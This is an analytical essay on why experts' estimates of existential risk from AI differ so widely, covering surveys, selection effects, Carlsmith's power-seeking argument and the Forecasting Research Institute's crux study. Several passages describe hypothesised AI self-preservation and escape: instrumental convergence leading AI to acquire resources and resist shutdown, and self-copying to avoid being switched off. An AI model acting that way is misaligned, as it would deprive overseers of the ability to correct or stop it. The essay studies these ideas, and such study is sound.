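The well-informed expert has strong evidence on both sides, most of it pointing to safety. The ignorant expert has almost no evidence, so a small discovery could change their mind. If new evidence against a catastrophe raised N from 0.003 to 0.013 and reduced ignorance by the same amount, the ignorant expert's probability would fall from 25% to about 7%. A government that heard only "25%" from both experts wouldn't know that more research might be especially valuable in the ignorant expert's case.

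Lohn also shows that two people can give very different probabilities with the same Belief. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, who gave probabilities of about 25% and 0.1% before they debated. Both groups could have had a Belief of only 0.05% if the sceptics had much more evidence against a catastrophe and the worried forecasters were much more ignorant. The two groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe.

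This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn infers from the groups' arguments that their Beliefs probably differed, and he knows of no study that has asked experts about AI risk in this way. His paper also shows how easily definitions get confused, since it describes the same 25% as a forecast of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction in another.

Lohn's formula for converting to a probability also leaves out I, which amounts to assuming that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the known evidence. If the ignorant expert instead divided their ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, they would answer 49.9% rather than 25%.

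When combining experts' estimates, we must also choose how to treat the percentage they don't assign to catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, each has given some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, and a standard rule gives a combined Belief of 32%. If they assign the rest to safety, each has given strong evidence against catastrophe, and the same rule gives 4.2%.

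Lohn proposes that policymakers continue to ask for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The answers would still be guesses, and he grants that they might be less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice estimating. But they would help show whether two people disagree about the evidence or about how much anyone knows.

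### The LEAP panel's misreported question

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on LEAP said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A blog post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointed out that the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes rather than a probability of rapid progress.

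Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the vote share for "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another panellist who is certain that progress won't be rapid, but expects 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" by mistake, would give the same answer.

The institute had a good reason to ask experts to predict the panel's votes. In 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the votes and score the predictions. After the criticism, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

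The correction fixed the description, but it couldn't fix the answers of panellists who had misread the question. At least one said publicly that he had misread it and given his own probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same. The institute argued that the mistake had little effect on its main findings, which is fair, as this was one of 18 questions. But the mistake affected the number a reader would need to combine LEAP's separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress into a single estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

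Another objection in the blog post was that even the "slow" scenario assumed very capable AI, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable option. This objection is somewhat weaker now that AI has improved, but the choice of scenarios could still have influenced the answers.

### The same words, different answers

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question, so wording is not the main cause of the disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general question from the 2023 survey. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

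By a rough calculation, little of this spread comes from wording. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. The means for the general question and the one about high-level machine intelligence, 16.2% and 9%, were only about 7 points apart. If answers to both questions were equally spread out and were pooled in equal numbers, the difference in wording would account for only about 2% of the total variance.

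Researchers may have understood the general question differently, because it had no deadline and "severe disempowerment" can be read in several ways. But the 2022 tournament set a date and defined extinction precisely, and the middle 90% of its estimates of extinction by AI still ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the general question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Respondents with similar sources of information can therefore give similar answers to the question. This is weak evidence about people, because the models were probably repeating much the same training text, including published surveys.

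Surveying a different group can change the estimate far more than changing the wording did in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at an event about AI at Harvard University. Before the event, they answered nearly the same general question as the AI researchers. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. The organisers had added a short qualification to the question and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI.

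## How the choice of experts changes the estimates

Nobody has studied a real AI catastrophe, so survey organisers have to decide what related knowledge makes someone an expert on one. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the 2023 survey of AI researchers defined experts too narrowly. She objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics.

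Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report how four groups answered the same question in 2012 and 2013. Respondents had to assume that machines would someday do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. These are the mean probabilities they gave to the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe:

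| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

The estimates are long out of date, but differences in question wording can't explain why the highest group mean was four times the lowest. The two more worried groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted.

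### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for beliefs that could explain such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. About 10% (111 people) took part. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

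Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off if it behaved badly, and that catastrophic risk was generally overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

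Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Field also asked how well participants knew some terms from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose one system is built to cure malaria and another to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Both would get further with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off too early. Both therefore have a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, although nobody gave them those aims. This is the main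 argument for expecting even an AI with a harmless goal to resist control.

Experts disagree about how far the argument goes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country can want power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it also cares a little about their people. An AI might similarly want some power but not enough to seek human extinction. An expert can therefore know the argument well and still think the risk is low.

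Field's detailed results show that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract mistakenly states that only 21% "had heard of" it.

People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were also less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but this link was weaker. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

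### Does knowledge cause worry?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the arguments, and would worry more if they had. The survey included a small test of this, in which each participant read a short, randomly chosen passage and then rated the statements again. Three of the four passages warned about advanced technology, including one from Joy's 2000 essay, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed after any of them. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a subject, so the test doesn't rule out Field's explanation. But 51% of participants already expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them evidently accepted something like instrumental convergence without knowing its name.

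Worry could also lead people to read more about AI safety, rather than the other way around. The 2023 survey has the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say they can't tell whether thinking about the subject raised people's estimates or concern led them to think about it.

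The pattern isn't consistent even within that survey. On the question about high-level machine intelligence, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and those who had thought more gave a higher median to an extremely good one, 15% compared with 10%. But in another table in the paper, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The two results can't both be right, because a group with a median of 5% can't have most of its members above 10%.

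A skewed sample may be enough to explain Field's correlation. The AI safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They strongly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and they knew the safety terms much better than other participants. By a rough calculation, seven such people could account for most of the correlation of −0.23, even if familiarity made no difference among the other participants. The survey is therefore poor evidence that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

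### Who goes into AI safety

A group's estimates can be high because worried people are more likely to join it, even if nothing its members learned raised their estimates. Suppose 900 of 1,000 computer scientists put the risk at 2%, the other 100 put it at 30%, and nobody changes their mind. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into AI safety, the field will consist of 9 people who say 2% and 20 who say 30%. Its median will be 30%, while the median for all computer scientists is 2%.

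Surveys of the field show the high estimates this argument predicts. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The lowest answer, 5%, was the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers acknowledge that the respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve their attention. The blogger titotal adds in a comment that people who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

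Another commenter complained of an echo chamber in which the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them essays by leading members of the same community, and then asked for their views. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the essays.

The choice of people matters even within AI safety. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median of 30% for the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what their users intended. The mean was 40%, but MIRI staff averaged 80% and respondents from other named organisations averaged 28%.

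Another survey from about the same time reached 75 people from a wider range of organisations and had a mean of 23%, even though its question also covered deliberate misuse. One of its organisers compared the two surveys in a comment on Bensinger's results. MIRI staff were 19% of those who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 2% in the other. If MIRI staff average 80% and everyone else 28%, the difference in MIRI's share would change the overall mean by about 8 percentage points, or half the gap between the surveys.

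Selection can also affect which arguments reach the public. People who find the case for catastrophe convincing may spend their careers improving it, while those who find it absurd are unlikely to spend ten years refuting it. A newcomer who compares the best arguments on each side may find the worried side better prepared, whether or not it is right.

But the same reasoning applies to other groups. People who think advanced AI is very dangerous may refuse to help build it, which would leave AI research to more optimistic people. A forecaster who becomes alarmed may leave forecasting to work on AI safety. So sceptics can't discount the safety researchers' estimates and accept everyone else's as neutral.

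Experts also disagreed about this risk long before anyone could make a career of preventing it. Müller and Bostrom cite an early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

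### Money and reputation

We can't tell which estimates of AI risk are wrong by looking at experts' incentives, which could bias them in either direction. Some critics think AI safety researchers have a reason to exaggerate, because their salaries, grants and status depend on other people taking the risk seriously. By the same reasoning, AI developers have a reason to play the risk down, because their profits depend on people wanting the technology.

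If working for a company made people play down the risk, researchers in industry should give lower estimates than academics. In the 2023 survey, both groups had a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. In a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, described by Responsible AI UK, academics and people in industry were equally likely to name existential risk as their greatest worry. This is some evidence against a large effect of pay, but not against a small one. The comparison is also imperfect because academics may hope for jobs or funding from AI companies.

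Reputation could influence estimates too. Bensinger suggests that scientists sound sober when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like crackpots when they call it likely. One person recalled feeling odd about answering 65% in an earlier survey because they expected respected colleagues to say 10%. If many people hold back, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements. Bensinger's did produce higher figures than most public estimates, but three earlier anonymous surveys had notably lower ones.

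Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 survey, and some researchers told Scientific American that such funding links might have influenced the questions. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people assume.

### The people who don't reply

Even a well-chosen group can give a misleading result if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the two more worried groups had response rates of 49% and 65%, compared with 10% and 29% for the less worried groups. The mean estimate among everyone who replied was 18%. If everyone invited had replied and each group's mean had stayed the same, the overall mean would have been about 12%.

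The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. Of those who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The share among all the invited researchers could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents would have given that answer, to about 91%, if all of them would have. The survey is informative only if nonrespondents had broadly similar views to respondents.

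Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part, sent repeated reminders, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about catastrophe. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the survey didn't mainly attract people with a strong prior interest in the subject.

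They also used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the overall estimate, since their median was the same as the academics'. People in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate. Researchers who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall estimate slightly.

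Such checks can't detect differences of opinion about AI between people with the same job and number of citations. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates how worried AI researchers are. Mitchell also ignored her invitation, but her reason was unrelated to her views. She generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract people who are more junior and have less email to deal with. Nobody knows which kind of refusal was more common.

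### Estimates from 241 language models

Surveying AI language models might seem to avoid these problems, because models don't leave invitations unanswered or depend on grants. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's general question about extinction or disempowerment. Each model answered five times at each of its available reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a question before answering.

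The median estimate was 10%, and the models' answers varied far less than the researchers' had. Estimates from newer models varied even less than those from older ones, but they weren't higher. The typical estimate did rise with the model's price, from 7% for some of the cheapest models to 13% for some of the most expensive. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI.

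Agreement among 241 models is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts. Combining independent estimates helps because their errors tend to cancel out, but shared errors don't. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *r*, then *n* estimates are worth about as much as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, estimates from 241 models are worth only about two independent ones. The same formula applies to people who read the same essays and attend the same conferences. With a correlation of 0.2, estimates from the 59 people at the 2026 summit are worth about five independent ones.

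Nobody has measured the correlation for the models, but it is probably high, because they learned from much the same text. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and may have relied on such sources in others without mentioning them. Developers also train models to give answers that people find acceptable, which may discourage extreme ones. If the 10% figure largely reflects what researchers have already said, treating it as further support for their estimates counts the same opinions twice.

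Kauk also considers whether the more capable models may be starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities. The higher estimates from expensive models would fit this, but price is only a rough guide to capability. A better test would be to train a model without any published estimates of the risk and see whether it still gives a figure of about 10%.

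## Beliefs that separate the worried from the sceptical

Two people can disagree moderately about each step of an argument and still disagree enormously about its conclusion. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires six things to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the risk at 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who gives each a 30% chance puts it at 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. Neither person is close to certain about any step, but the first estimate is about 360 times the second.

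Worried and sceptical forecasters really differ by about this much. To find out why, researchers have broken the case for catastrophe into premises, had the two sides question each other for weeks, and compared the arguments that experts make in public.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied probabilities in this way while working at Open Philanthropy. His argument concerns what will happen by 2070:

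1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or business strategy. This AI also makes plans and understands how power would help it.
2. People have strong incentives to build such AI.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that will, but that still look attractive to use.
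4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a 65% chance, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 40% if the first two are true, which multiply to 21%. His overall estimate was about 5%, so he must have given the last three premises together about a one-in-four chance if the first three are true.

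Other people can get very different totals without rejecting any premise outright. Suppose two readers accept the one-in-four chance for the last three premises. One gives the first three 90%, 90% and 80%, and gets a total of 16%. The other gives them 40%, 50% and 10%, and gets 0.5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes can lead to a large revision, since raising each of the six probabilities by about an eighth (from 65% to 73%, for example) is enough to double the total.

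Critics object that this method can make a disaster look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three versions of the problem. People may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world that had already built powerful AI and failed to make it safe, the later premises might seem much more likely than they do today. People may also hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so dividing an argument into more steps lowers the combined probability. Six premises at 90% each, for example, give 53%.

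The third problem is that a disaster could happen even if some of the premises are false. Someone might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release it by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. Other routes can add a lot to the total risk. For example, three independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe.

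These are reasons to multiply carefully, but a single overall guess hides how many things have to happen. Carlsmith checked his answer by restating the argument with fewer premises and in terms of things going well. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future like this one generally turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

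### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

Carlsmith's premises show where people could disagree, and in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out where they actually did. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. They later published the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), according to the Longterm Wiki entry *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

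The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views. Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worry, so the organisers chose a smaller group and gave it more time.

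The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to give a figure above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

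The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky on the importance of AI, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count under this definition, although Carlsmith would count it.

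| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Writers who cite this study often seem to contradict one another because some use the first column and others the second. Lohn's paper on ignorance uses the starting medians, written as the decimals 0.25 and 0.001, while the institute's own summary uses the final medians of 20% and 0.12%. The concerned median was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and 167 times at the end. Some individuals were much closer than the medians. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

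The arguments seem to have caused little of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Such small changes may be common in projects of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars asked about their own adversarial collaborations reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

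Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, the organisers asked everyone to list the best arguments on each side, and the arguments people listed for their opponents mostly matched those the opponents listed for themselves.

The two sides also disagreed when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median probability was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

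### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter in dispute. The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated what the risk would have to be if it didn't.

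They scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to change a person's estimate. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The question is a fairly good crux for her, because the event might well happen and either answer would noticeably change her estimate.

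An alarming event can be a poor crux if it is very unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%, about 13 times its original level. But the sceptics gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much from finding out whether they happened.

To make the scores easier to interpret, the organisers compared them with the score for a perfect question, one that would reveal for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The best question for each side asked whether people on that side would change their minds:

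- **For the sceptics:** Will the median superforecaster from the tournament put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more in 2030? This scored 1.15% of the maximum.
- **For the concerned:** Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk has halved? This scored 2.43% of the maximum.

If people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen evidence that would convince you too, so the participants weren't necessarily planning just to adopt the majority view. But this reasoning applies only to people you trust, and the question about alignment researchers scored zero for the median sceptic.

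The next-best questions also differed. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would develop technology that could kill everyone, and whether AI would influence an election on its own initiative. The concerned participants wanted to know whether major powers would go to war, whether AI would develop certain dangerous abilities, and whether researchers would find a solution to the alignment problem that most experts would accept in principle.

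Several popular topics turned out not to matter, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and whether the American government would require companies to test AI before releasing it. Both scored zero for the median person on each side. Participants disagreed strongly about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, with a median probability of 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics. They also disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten people said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

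The organisers also looked for questions that would bring the two sides closer together. The best one asked whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The organisers illustrate its effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
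|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate during the project | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found these abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart. The question still counts as a good one because both thought such a finding unlikely, and the gap would narrow without it. On average, the answer should reduce the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. Most of that reduction would come from Yael becoming less worried, and almost none from Blake becoming more worried.

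The 5% result shows that no single question on the list explains much of the disagreement, but it leaves open whether a large amount of evidence could settle it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change their mind much. For example, they can't give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later reach 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move people. More evidence could also emerge in the 70 years between 2030 and 2100.

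Little evidence suggests that people are good at predicting how they would change their minds. The concerned participants twice considered the question about AI killing growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes, their median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without the event. Several had said that new AI policies would hardly affect their views, but some lowered their estimates during the project because of new political attention to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary complained that some definitions were confusing and that one condition was much harder to meet than the others.

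### Agreement over a thousand years

Both sides expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Doubt about whether such AI is possible therefore can't explain the gap between these two groups.

The two groups disagreed about how soon after that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned.

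At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, a fall of half in the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10. The medians were:

| When AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
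| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' answers for the three periods add up to more than 30% because they are medians. The concerned participants thought humanity would probably be safe if it got through this century, while the sceptics expected the danger to build slowly. The sceptics were therefore far from confident that AI would turn out well, and one of them called a 1% risk high.

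Timing explains only part of the disagreement, though. The thousand-year question also counts outcomes in which everyone survives but life is miserable, and the two sides had never differed much on these. The concerned group's median probability of a large fall in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI was 2%, and the sceptics' was 4%. For extinction by 2100 through such misuse, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold difference. For extinction by 2100 because AI intentionally kills everyone, they were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference.

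The two sides disagreed most about whether AI itself would set out to kill everyone this century. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to different beliefs about how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field, how often it will develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. The concerned participants expected instrumental convergence to make AI with almost any goal dangerous. The sceptics agreed that this was possible but saw no strong reason to expect it.

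### Which side has to prove its case

These differences stemmed from a disagreement about how to make forecasts. The sceptics tended to start from base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past. Societies usually change slowly, new technologies take a long time to spread, and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought that AI would change the world too much for most base rates to be useful, so they relied more on reasoning about AI itself. When they looked for a precedent, they chose the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.

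A base rate depends on which past events count as similar. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to turn a record into a forecast, says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Here are three possible comparisons, with invented counts in the second and third:

| Comparison | Record | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
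| Centuries of human existence | 0 extinctions in 2,000 | 0.05% |
| New technologies that people feared would kill everyone | 0 extinctions in 10 | 8% |
| Species that met a much more intelligent one | 5 extinctions in 10 | 50% |

These answers differ by a factor of 1,000, more than the two groups' medians did. The rule doesn't specify which comparison to use. A forecaster has to decide whether to compare advanced AI to an ordinary century, a new machine or a new species, and that decision already involves reasoning about the particular case.

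None of the three fits well. The 2,000 centuries all came before advanced AI. Carlsmith points out flaws in the comparison with other species. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can influence many aspects of how they build AI. Chimpanzees are also much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice.

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone, while the concerned participants thought it was that people will live safely alongside something more intelligent than they are. One concerned participant, whom the organisers call Teshi, explained the difference with the same kind of multiplication that Carlsmith used. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small risk,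 whereas Teshi's side multiplies the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive and gets a small chance of survival. If survival requires six things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk of catastrophe is 74%.

Each calculation assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Survival requires a long list of successes only if AI is dangerous by default, and extinction requires a long list of failures only if AI is safe by default. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned side put the list of necessary successes first among its own arguments, but the sceptics left it out of their summary of that side's case. If the reader is right, the sceptics understood most of their opponents' arguments but may have missed the one about whether AI is dangerous by default.

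Other readers argued about who had the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried side relies on long theoretical arguments because nobody has ever built artificial general intelligence or a technology that could kill everyone. A sceptic can point to that record, while a worried person has to explain why the future will be different. Another reader accepted this explanation but thought it didn't help the worried side, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to convince a group of people selected for their accurate forecasts. That reader also thought the worried participants had more reason to be biased, since they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

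Sceptics are right to be suspicious of long arguments about the future, but a low estimate of the risk needs justification too. An estimate of 0.1% implies that someone who made 1,000 such forecasts would be wrong about only one of them. The historical record doesn't easily support that much confidence, because it contains no case of people living safely alongside a superior intelligence. The superforecasters' track record is evidence for the sceptics' view, but it comes from events with much better base rates.

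One of the questions Rosenberg and colleagues list for future research is whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to, as another commenter suggested.

The organisers chose the 22 participants for their disagreement and their skill in argument, so the group can't represent AI researchers or the public. The project is therefore better evidence of how two groups reasoned than of how common each kind of reasoning is. It also took place more than three years ago, weeks after the release of GPT-4.

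### What podcast guests disagree about

A more recent study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), uses a larger sample and didn't need anyone's cooperation because it drew on existing interviews. It analysed the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American interview programme, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The researchers used AI language models to find each guest's conclusions about AI and list the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision.

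The models sorted the premises into five types:

- **Factual:** what is true now, such as "no complex software has ever been free of bugs indefinitely".
- **Forecast:** what will be true, such as "AI systems will learn to modify themselves".
- **Causal:** what leads to what, such as "a personal AI assistant will block attempts to manipulate its owner".
- **Evaluative:** what is good or bad.
- **Definitional:** what a word means or what counts as an example of it.

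They also added premises that a guest had evidently assumed but not stated. About three quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these added premises.

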